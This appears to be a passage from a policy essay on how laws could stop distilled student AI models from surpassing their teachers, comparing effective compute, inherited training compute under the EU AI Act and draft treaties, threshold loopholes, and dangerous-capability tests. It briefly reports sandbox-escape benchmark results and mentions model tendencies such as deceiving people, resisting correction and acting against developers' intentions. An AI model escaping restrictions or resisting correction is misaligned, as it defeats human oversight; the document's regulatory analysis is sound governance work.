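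Given enough data, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation. Distillation was more efficient only up to a certain training budget, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. Imitation alone therefore seems a poor way to achieve recursive improvement. But the study deliberately excluded the outside checks and human text that helped phi-4 surpass its teacher. It also provides little evidence about reasoning, because most of its models scored barely above chance on GSM8K, a test of school maths, and on MMLU.

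### Uneven students

A distilled student's abilities don't rise together as those of the reference models do. S has the average of a reference model trained with 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, but no amount of compute would make the reference recipe produce S's profile. Converting each domain separately makes this obvious. With an assumed slope of 6 in every domain, the ratios are:

| Domain (invented scores) | S's lead in points | S's effective compute relative to T's |
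|---|---|---|
| Maths | +12 | 100 |
| Coding | +4 | 4.6 |
| Science questions | +2 | 2.2 |
| Factual recall | −26 | 0.00005 |
| Instruction-following | −9 | 0.03 |
| Offensive cyber | +8 | 22 |
| Biology troubleshooting | −5 | 0.15 |

The overall figure of 0.46 is the geometric mean of these seven numbers, but it does not describe any of them. The extremes are partly artificial, because a real model family would have a different slope in each domain. Suppose factual recall rises by 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. S's deficit of 26 points then corresponds to one twentieth of T's compute, or 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is the amount used to train S. On that assumption, S's factual recall is normal for its training compute, so distillation did not improve it, although it greatly improved S's maths.

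Real estimates vary just as much. Google made Minerva by further training its PaLM models on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. This specialised data had an effect similar to distillation, though Minerva wasn't a distilled student. Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 1,700 on the competition problems in MATH, but only 5 on GSM8K. When the model could also generate many solutions and submit the most common answer, the estimate for MATH rose to 1.2 million. They considered some of these values implausibly high and suspected that the data didn't follow a straight line.

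They also point out that if extra compute barely raises scores on a test, even a small improvement will look like a very large gain in effective compute. A regulator who saw that a student had 100 times its teacher's effective compute in maths should therefore check how much maths scores rise with compute before concluding that the student was extraordinary.

### How fast recipes improve

Developers find better methods and data every year, so newer models need less compute than the reference recipe does to reach a given score, even without a teacher. If S is newer than T, some of its ninefold gain would have happened anyway. How much depends on the yearly rate of improvement, usually called algorithmic progress, and researchers' estimates of that rate differ enormously.

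The usual source for the low end is a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, who later led the work behind Epoch's index. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. That figure covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold each year from 2023 to 2025. It fits a trend line to the models that needed the least compute for their level of capability, and it includes gains from later stages of training. "Catch-up" means that it tracks the fall in compute needed to reach a level that some earlier model had already reached.

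In December 2025, Ho and colleagues published new estimates based on their capability scale. These were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a yearly gain of several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

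MIRI's upper figure is probably too high as a measure of how much methods have improved. Developers may tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training text over time. Many newer models also do extra reasoning when they answer, which a count of training compute doesn't include. Distillation probably inflates the figure too. Many small, efficient models learned from larger ones, and they look more efficient than they are if the larger model's training compute is left out. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from distillation, which the law would regulate.

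Even with perfect records, it would be hard to separate ordinary progress from distillation. Epoch suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data rather than new algorithms, and a teacher's answers are one source of better data.

If the assessor tests both models and keeps the reference family fixed, the dispute over yearly progress doesn't affect the ratio between S and T. A law should not let anyone skip the tests and multiply a model's training compute by an assumed gain for its date, because the result would then depend on the disputed rate. Suppose S came out two years after the reference family. At a gain of 3 times a year, its 2 × 10²⁴ operations would count as 1.8 × 10²⁵, or 0.45 times T's effective compute. At 60 times a year, they would count as 7.2 × 10²⁷, or 180 times T's.

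Efficiency gains may also depend on a model's size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a survey by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate and couldn't simply be scaled up from smaller versions. If a new recipe is nine times as efficient for large models but only three times as efficient for small ones, two reasonable definitions of the gain give different results. The gain could be how much more compute the old recipe needs to match the new model, or how much less compute the new recipe needs to match an old model. Effective compute here uses the first definition, and a law would have to specify that choice.

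### Triggers for testing and limits on growth

AI companies have used effective compute for the easier task of deciding when to test a model. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments released in September 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, used a twofold increase. Both companies compared a new model with their own earlier models, not with a teacher.

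If T had been the last model tested, S's 0.46 on all seven domains would not have triggered either rule. Its 2.15 without factual recall would have triggered OpenAI's rule but not Anthropic's, and its 4.6 with a slope of 3 would have triggered both. An unreliable measure is tolerable here because a false alarm leads only to a round of testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* later improved the process by dividing it into a preliminary and a comprehensive assessment and applying the fourfold figure to domains relevant to serious risks. S's factor of 22 in offensive cyber would then have triggered the comprehensive assessment, however poorly it recalled facts.

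The companies' current documents put less emphasis on this kind of comparison. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has chapters on a safety roadmap and on risk reports but no longer has a separate chapter on capability assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three categories of dangerous capability. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Preparedness Framework does not depend on specific compute thresholds in law, though these differ from a company's own multiples of effective compute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

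Effective compute is useful for a law about students and teachers mainly because it makes gaps comparable across generations of models. Suppose the reference family gains 6 points per tenfold increase in compute when scores are around 60, but only 1 point when they are around 95. A 2-point lead then corresponds to 2.15 times as much effective compute in the first case and 100 times as much in the second.

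Effective compute also helps a legislator choose a margin, because the margin can be understood without reference to the test. A factor of 2 is the improvement a developer would get by doubling the size of an ordinary training run. It is also worth about eight months of ordinary progress if effective compute grows by a factor of 3 a year, or about two months if it grows by a factor of 60.

Factors from successive generations multiply, so a regulator can limit a whole chain of models as well as each step. If every student has 1.5 times its teacher's effective compute, the fifth student has 7.6 times as much as the first teacher. A law could allow each of those steps but cap the total at 4, which would rule out the fourth student. The regulator would have to keep the reference models, run them on each new set of tests, and add a larger model when the old ones could no longer solve enough tasks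 to give a usable line. Gains in one domain can offset losses in another in the overall figure, so the regulator would also need a separate cap for each domain the law is meant to control.

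## Counting the teacher's training compute instead of comparing abilities

Retesting a family of reference models for every new student would take a lot of work. Laws and treaty drafts mostly avoid this by limiting the number of operations that go into a model, which a developer can add up without testing anything. Unlike effective compute, which starts from test scores, this count includes only operations actually performed.

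The main advantage of counting training compute is that the answer is available before the model is trained, when there are no test scores. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), tells developers to estimate a model's compute before the main training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total will pass the legal threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit abilities directly, but their draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limits compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. The Commission likewise calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities.

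### Three totals for one student

The total compute used to train the hypothetical student S depends on which computation is included. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

| What the count includes (invented figures) | S's total | Compared with 10²⁵ |
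|---|---|---|
| S's own training | 2 × 10²⁴ | one fifth |
| Also generating S's training data | 5 × 10²⁴ | half |
| Also training the teacher T | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 times |

A teacher's training compute is called inherited compute when a rule adds it to the student's own. The last row adds S's inherited compute of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and S passes the threshold only when this is included.

If T had a teacher of its own, a consistent rule would add that model's compute as well, so

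total(student) = own training + data generation + total(teacher)

A student's total includes its teacher's total plus the compute used to train the student and generate its data, so it is always higher than the teacher's, however poorly the student performs. If S scored zero in all seven domains, its total would still be 4.5 × 10²⁵, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for T. A law that prohibited students from surpassing their teachers would ban all distillation if it used this count.

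Leaving out inherited compute causes the opposite problem. S then has one eighth of T's total and looks far inferior, although it beats T in four of the seven domains. Most students take less compute to train than their teachers, so this count would rate nearly all of them as inferior. Neither count measures what the two models can do.

Counting the compute a student inherits from its teacher can still enforce a ceiling, because the total can only rise from one generation to the next. How well this works depends on how high the ceiling is and what the rule counts.

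### What the EU counts

The European Commission uses two of the three totals. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, it counts the operations that directly update the model's parameters. The usual threshold is 10²³, and S exceeds it with 2 × 10²⁴. To decide whether the model poses systemic risk, the developer must count all the compute that contributed to its capabilities, including the generation of any synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, which brings the total for S to 5 × 10²⁴.

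Developers must also count the compute used to generate data they discard. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100. This could easily determine whether S is over the threshold. Suppose the 3 × 10²⁴ operations covered only the answers that S trained on, and the developer had kept one answer in ten. Generation would then have taken 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and S's total would be 3.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold even without any inherited compute. Filtering like this helps students surpass their teachers, so the rule happens to add the most to the compute count for the kind of distillation that a legislator would worry about.

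The Commission, however, lets developers leave out the training of a "parent model" used in distillation. They may also leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, the training of models that only score answers, safety testing, and experiments whose results they threw away. The Commission says these exclusions may change as technology evolves.

For an ordinary large language model, the Commission accepts a shortcut:

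training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For phi-4, with 14 billion parameters and about 10 trillion training tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations. That is less than a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, before adding the compute used to generate data. OpenAI's compute for training GPT-4o does not affect the total. Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10²⁴ for a model whose true total was 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

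Under another rule, a company that modifies another company's model takes on the legal duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

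This is the closest EU law comes to a test of when further training has produced a new model, but it measures the amount of training, not whether the model got better. Suppose a second company trains S further on answers from a new teacher. If the company knows that S took 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, it becomes a provider after using 6.7 × 10²³ more. If it doesn't know, it becomes one after 3.3 × 10²², a twentieth as many.

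The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If T's developer also made S, the Commission might regard S as a later stage of T, leaving no second model to compare. A rival company that trained S on exactly the same data would plainly have made a new model. T's developer could reply that S had its own pre-training run.

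Even in the EU, compute doesn't always decide how a model is classified. A developer above the threshold can present benchmark results to argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. Disputed cases therefore still involve measuring ability, even though these are the cases where legislators most hoped to avoid it.

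### Counting the whole ancestry

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a rule that does count the teacher's training compute. Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ operations, and governments would prohibit any above 10²⁷. At 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, S would have to be reported but would be well below the threshold for prohibition.

His definition works backwards from the finished model and includes every digital computation whose result could have changed it. If some of the input came from another AI system, the computations behind that system count too, and the tracing stops only where a person significantly changed the input. For a distilled model, this means adding the teacher's training compute to the student's.

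Because the definition describes a set of computations, a shared ancestor counts once. Suppose T teaches two students like S, both of those students teach a third, and each of the three students adds 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding the totals of the third student's two teachers to its own compute would give 9.5 × 10²⁵, but this counts T's 4 × 10²⁵ operations twice. Counting them once gives 5.5 × 10²⁵. A law would have to specify which total to use.

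The exception for human changes is harder to apply. If people rewrote T's answers before S trained on them, S might inherit none of T's training compute, and a developer could pay for just enough editing to qualify. Aguirre also leaves out trial models that people discarded. If a developer trained twenty students and a manager picked the best, only that one would count. If a program picked the best, all twenty would seem to count, because each result could have changed the choice.

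The ceiling of 10²⁷ operations would do little to limit a long chain of students that each take little compute to train. T starts with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and each generation like S adds 5 × 10²⁴, so the chain could run to 192 students before reaching the ceiling. Each student might not be better than the last, but if it were, the compute count wouldn't reflect the improvement. Aguirre accepts that better algorithms may force governments to lower the ceiling, and that compute could become largely irrelevant, in which case they would need rules based on risk or capability.

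### A ceiling low enough to matter

The draft from Scher and colleagues sets much lower limits. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement would count as post-training and be limited to 10²³ operations. The 10²⁴ limit is below the 3 × 10²⁴ they give for DeepSeek-V3, a near-frontier model in 2025, partly because they expect later models to get more out of each operation.

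S's own training would make it illegal, whichever model taught it. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so neither T's training nor the generation of T's answers counts towards S's limit. A smaller student trained with 9 × 10²³ operations would be under the ceiling even with T as its teacher. Generating the training data would only require running an existing model, which the draft generally allows, though its separate restrictions on AI research might prevent it.

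The draft can also control distillation through its list of approved techniques. For any run above 10²², the developer must hand over the training code and all the training data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run. The developer may use only techniques on the list. The draft counts data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so the body that keeps the list could leave distillation off it or allow only some forms. Neither choice would require comparing the student with the teacher.

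The draft requires no approval for training runs below 10²² FLOP. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster it would leave unmonitored, could complete a run of that size in about a week, but would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Small students could therefore learn from powerful existing teachers without anyone checking, and the draft relies on the students' size to keep them harmless.

### Getting under the threshold

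*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes two ways to use distillation to avoid a compute threshold. One is to train a teacher above the threshold, keep it secret and sell only a student trained below it. T and S fit this description, with T at four times the EU's threshold and S at half of it.

Before the European Commission published its guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos found that the AI Act didn't address distillation. The Commission has since narrowed this gap by counting the compute used to generate training data, but S is still below the threshold. T might be regulated, though, because the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product it sells. A regulator could argue that generating the product's training data is such a process. T's developer would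 then have duties for T, but this wouldn't bring S above the threshold.

In the other method, no model exceeds the threshold. A developer starts with a teacher below it and distils a student as capable as a larger model that would have exceeded it. This works only if the student surpasses its teacher, and counting inherited compute may not put the student over the threshold. If the teacher took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and the student adds 10²⁴, the total is 9 × 10²⁴, which is still legal.

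Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. A regulator could treat a student as above the threshold whenever its teacher is, which would cover S but not the student in the second method. Or it could lower the threshold for distilled models by the amount of compute that distillation saves. They estimate that saving at up to tenfold, which would lower the EU's threshold to 10²⁴. Both students would then be covered, provided the second one's total was above 10²⁴.

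The tenfold figure is weakly supported. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Another student, MiniMA, took 50 times less compute than its teacher. Several of their other examples compare the sizes of the student and teacher, which doesn't show how much compute was saved, especially if the student was also worse. They acknowledge that the underlying experiments weren't designed to measure savings.

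Their figures for a related technique, reincarnation, suggest that distillation saves less compute when the student is supposed to surpass its teacher than when it only has to match it. In reincarnation, a model that learns by trial and error builds on the work of an earlier one. Compared with training from scratch, this took 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier model, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it. If distillation works similarly, a law aimed at students that surpass their teachers should lower the threshold by a factor of 2 to 5. The EU's limit would then be between 2 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴, and S's total of 5 × 10²⁴ would be at the top of that range.

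In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that was similar to the first remedy. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train, and any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. It would not have covered S, because T took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The state later amended the act, so the 2025 wording is a useful example of drafting but not a reliable guide to current law.

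### Whether anyone can trace the operations

A developer could object that it cannot link the compute spent on synthetic data to the final training set. Engineers generate text with several models, rewrite some of it, remove duplicates, discard most of it and reuse the rest in later projects. By the end, they may not know which operations produced which sentence.

The EU's method largely solves this for data that a company generates itself. Discarded samples count too, so the developer doesn't have to work out which operations produced which sentences. It can calculate the total compute by multiplying the number of chips used for generation by the hours they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Text reused in several projects is still a problem because the guidelines don't explain how to divide its compute among them.

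The European Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. The exemption is realistic, but it gives developers an easy way to lower their compute totals. If S's developer published the training data, S's total would fall from 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴ with no change to the model.

Public text would be an even bigger problem under Aguirre's rule. Someone who posts a chatbot's answer without editing it hasn't made a significant change, so a model that later trains on that web page would inherit the chatbot's entire training compute. Read literally, the rule would give almost every new language model a long list of teachers. It would be workable only with the same kind of minimum share that stops a developer from naming a convenient teacher.

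The developer would also need figures from other companies. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training compute, so an outsider can estimate phi-4's own total but not its inherited compute. Aguirre proposes starting with quarterly good-faith estimates and working towards a cryptographically certified total attached to each model output. A student's developer could then read the teacher's total from the answers it bought. But copying an answer as ordinary text would remove the label, and the companies would have to agree on what to count. Aguirre notes that the Frontier Model Forum's counting guidelines are less precise than his and include less compute.

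A legislator might soften the rule by having the student inherit only a fraction of its teacher's compute, perhaps in proportion to the share of its training data that came from the teacher. S would then rank above T only if it inherited more than 87.5% of T's compute. But the ranking would depend on how much of the data came from T, regardless of how much S learned from it.

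## Comparing dangerous capabilities

A legislator could compare the two models only in areas where a capable model might cause severe harm. OpenAI's safety policy tracks three such areas: offensive cyber, biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research. The number of operations that went into S doesn't show whether S could help someone hack into a bank. Averages and indices don't show this either, because they mix hacking with trivia.

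A rule limited to these areas would not affect most distillation. A student could beat its teacher at maths, translation and legal drafting without breaking the rule, and nobody would have to decide how many points of factual recall make up for a point of coding. Dangerous skills can grow out of ordinary ones, so a model that gets better at programming and at planning long tasks will probably get better at hacking too, even if its developer never intended that. This is a reason to test hacking directly rather than regulate everything that might contribute to it.

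Automated AI research is the most important capability to compare for a ban on self-improvement. Skill at hacking or virology is dangerous in itself, but does little to make the next model better. If S is better than T at designing training data, debugging experiments and choosing training methods, S can produce a better student than T could have, and that student may produce a better one still. This cycle slows down if S is worse than T at all of these tasks, even if S scores higher in competition maths.

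The seven domains of the invented pair don't include AI research, so the fourteen scores can't settle the question that the ban is about. S's 4-point lead in coding is a hint at best. A proper comparison might include tests like those in a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists five tests of AI research. The model has to find 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's chips, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing model through further training, and enter data-science competitions. The further-training test, PostTrainBench Lite, is close to the activity that a ban would prohibit. The AI system receives an open model, computing power and a goal, then chooses the data and training methods itself. A student that outscores its teacher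 on this test has become better than its teacher at improving AI models.

### Exceeding the teacher or crossing a level

A danger rule can be relative or absolute. A relative rule is met when the student's score in a dangerous domain c exceeds its teacher's by more than a margin m (s_c − t_c > m). An absolute rule is met when the student's score reaches a fixed level L (s_c ≥ L), regardless of the teacher's score. The danger-threshold test combines them by requiring that the student reach the level and the teacher fall below it.

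| Domain and level (invented scores) | T | S | Relative rule, margin of 5 | Absolute rule | Danger-threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, level 25 | 30 | 38 | caught | caught | not caught |
| Cyber, level 35 | 30 | 38 | caught | caught | caught |
| Cyber, level 50 | 30 | 38 | caught | not caught | not caught |
| Biology, level 35 | 45 | 40 | not caught | caught | not caught |
| Biology, level 50 | 45 | 40 | not caught | not caught | not caught |

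Biology with a level of 35 is a hard case because S is above the level but less capable than its teacher, T. Stopping S makes sense if T runs only on its developer's guarded servers and S will run on anyone's laptop, but it achieves very little if anyone can already download T. Neither an absolute nor a relative rule can distinguish these situations, because the scores are the same in both.

The choice between an absolute and a relative rule should depend on what the legislator fears. For weapons, the fear is that a model can do a particular harmful thing. It doesn't matter much whether its teacher was slightly better or worse at it, so an absolute rule fits. For automated research, the fear is improvement from one generation to the next, so a relative rule fits better, although a model that could do all of a laboratory's research would be alarming however it compared with its teacher. A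 law could easily use both rules.

### The European comparison

The EU's code of practice contains a rule, already in use, for comparing how dangerous AI models are. A developer compares its new model with a "safe reference model" separately for each of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyber attacks; and the manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. Loss of control includes AI systems that create or improve other AI models on their own.

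A teacher can be a reference model only if it meets three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the EU published the code's safety chapter, or have been through a full risk assessment, with its developer judging the risks acceptable and sending a report to the EU's AI Office. Second, the company making the comparison must know enough about the teacher's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code presumes that a company knows enough about its own models, but presumes this for another developer's model only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. Third, there must be no other good reason to think that the teacher's risks are unacceptable.

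These conditions would exclude most unauthorised distillation. A company that copied a rival's model by prompting it has no access to the parameters and probably couldn't show that it knew enough about the model by other means. T's own developer wouldn't have this problem.

The comparison has the three conditions described earlier, which cover foreseeable ways to cause harm, benchmark scores and other known differences between the models. The benchmarks can be "light-weight", so a developer can run them quickly, but they must be at least state of the art.

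The condition on known differences requires a developer to consider a model's tendencies and circumstances as well as its test scores. Tendencies include deceiving people and resisting correction. Circumstances include how the developer releases the model, how easily someone could strip out its safeguards and how well it runs in many copies at once. S trails T by 5 points in biology and would meet the benchmark condition, but it could fail the condition on known differences if T's developer let anyone download S while keeping T behind a monitored service. S might even fail because it is cheap to run. Distillation usually makes models cheaper, so a strict regulator could fail many students for that reason.

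The developer must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. If errors could plausibly hide a difference of 6 points, S's 5-point deficit in biology isn't a wide enough margin. Under the code, each comparison also covers only single versions of models, so an update to S would seem to need its own comparison.

A developer that passes can skip independent external testing for that risk, along with parts of the full assessment. This saves considerable time and resources, because external testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, enough staff and computing power, and enough time (the code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases). But if T loses its status as a safe reference model, the developer has six months to find another reference or carry out everything it skipped for S.

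The reference-model conditions also stop negligible increases from adding up unnoticed over several generations. A student that took the shortcut hasn't completed the full assessment, so on a strict reading it can't be the reference model for its own student. Each new model has to be compared with a fully assessed one. A law on distillation could copy this rule almost word for word. It would need to be more careful about copying the benchmark condition, because the code lets developers disregard minor gains that add no material risk, and the developer makes that judgment first.

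### Where OpenAI and Anthropic set the level

An absolute rule needs a capability threshold, and AI companies have more experience setting these than any legislature. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of release before it releases a model that reaches the High level. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release the model.

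In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without people. In cyber, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

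In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cyber. On 1 September, it decided that Astra was Critical. In the system card, published two days later, OpenAI also rated Astra High in biology and chemistry and below High in AI self-improvement. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High in cyber. If a law treated Sol as Astra's teacher, Astra would have surpassed it under a danger-threshold test set at Critical, but not at High.

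The relative comparison between the two models in cyber is easy, because Astra is ahead on everything:

| Cyber test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, analysing programs without their source code, four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench, breaking out of restricted environments | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, attacking real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
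| CyScenarioBench, long attacks, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The absolute judgment took more interpretation. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, supervising it but giving it no ideas. It broke into both. The browser took 29 hours, and then 12 more after the experts noticed that the version under attack lacked some of its normal protections. But Irregular, the outside laboratory that ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of FrontierCyber's seven hardest challenges. It is debatable whether OpenAI's two successes amount to "many" hardened systems. Given the doubt, OpenAI chose caution and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. A developer whose student would be banned has a strong incentive to decide the other way, so under a law,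 someone other than the developer should make the judgment.

For biology, OpenAI compares a model's scores with levels based on how experts did on the same tests. Astra's results show how much depends on the treatment of refusals:

| Biology test | OpenAI's level (%) | Astra's score (%) | Counting refusals as successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
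| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

Astra scores well below the level on tacit knowledge if refusals count as failures, and well above it if they count as successes. OpenAI counts them as successes because it wants an upper limit on what the model might be able to do. This is sensible under an absolute rule, but under a relative rule a teacher that refused every question would score 100%, and no student could surpass it.

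A legislator who restricts a relative rule to biology would still have to choose between an average, a majority and the other definitions, because the results vary between biology tests. The non-profit SecureBio also tested Astra before its release. When reproducing published biological AI models, Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Astra scored about the same as Sol on a test of knowledge about human pathogens (65.9% to 66.5%) and lower on another biology test (61.6% to 67.6%).

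OpenAI admits that it is hard to set thresholds for the most advanced biological abilities. It based its provisional thresholds for four new or retained tests on internal discussion, expert advice and, for three of them, a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all four. A legislator setting a threshold would have to rely on evidence of about the same quality.

*Section 2*, a third-party summary of the safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgment of risk. Anthropic still uses levels: CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons, CB-2 for help with new ones, and a separate level for automated AI research. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, and below the level for AI research. Opus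 5 was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in AI research, but far from able to replace the company's own scientists and engineers.

Anthropic also uses relative comparisons. The main conclusion of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares that model with Anthropic's more capable Opus and Mythos models and reaches a similar conclusion. A law on students and teachers would work in much the same way, since a new model causes less concern if it is less capable than one the company has already examined.

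It has the same weakness. Once a company has one very capable model, nearly everything else it makes will fall below the frontier. Anthropic rates the risk that Sonnet 5 will act against its developers' intentions as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A regulator would notice this increase by comparing Sonnet 5 with its predecessor, but could miss it by comparing Sonnet 5 with the frontier.

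Levels can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a change to the wording of CB-2. The earlier text described a model that helps moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach. Thezvi seems to be right about the wording, because a model could help a capable team a great deal without being able to replace its best virologist. Companies can revise voluntary policies as they like, so a law should define L in the statute or a regulation, where a developer can't reword it shortly before testing a new model.

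### Whether dangerous and general ability come apart

If hacking ability always rose in step with general ability, a danger rule would give nearly the same results as an index, and a regulator could use whichever was cheaper. Government tests of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer some evidence on whether the two abilities rise together, though it is less clear than it first looks.

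The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

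AISI warns that readers can't infer anything about other capabilities from these results. However, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a more general figure of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. That is almost the same as the cyber gap, so the lag in months gives little reason to think hacking is a special case.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, examined GLM-5.2 on a wider range of subjects. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability is similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. By that measure its hacking is slightly ahead of its general ability. The individual scores seem to show the opposite. The US column gives the best result among Claude Mythos Preview, Claude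 Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

| Test | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Best US score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | cyber | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | cyber | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
| PortBench | software | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| FrontierScience | science | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | science | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | maths | 95.5 | 97.7 | 2.2 |
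| OTIS AIME 2025 | maths | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| SMT 2025 | maths | 97.8 | 98.7 | 0.9 |

GLM-5.2 may be behind on hard, unfamiliar tasks in general, including hacking. It appears to have caught up in maths and science, but the maths tests are too easy for all of these models to show a large gap. The widest gap is on PortBench, which tests the harmless task of rewriting a program in another language. CAISI built PortBench and hasn't published it, so no model can have trained on it.

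A gap of 36 points is also consistent with a lag of a few months. AISI says that two models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, so a model that matched the best of February was suddenly far behind in points. If a law set the margin in points, the same margin would therefore represent much less time in a fast year than in a slow one.

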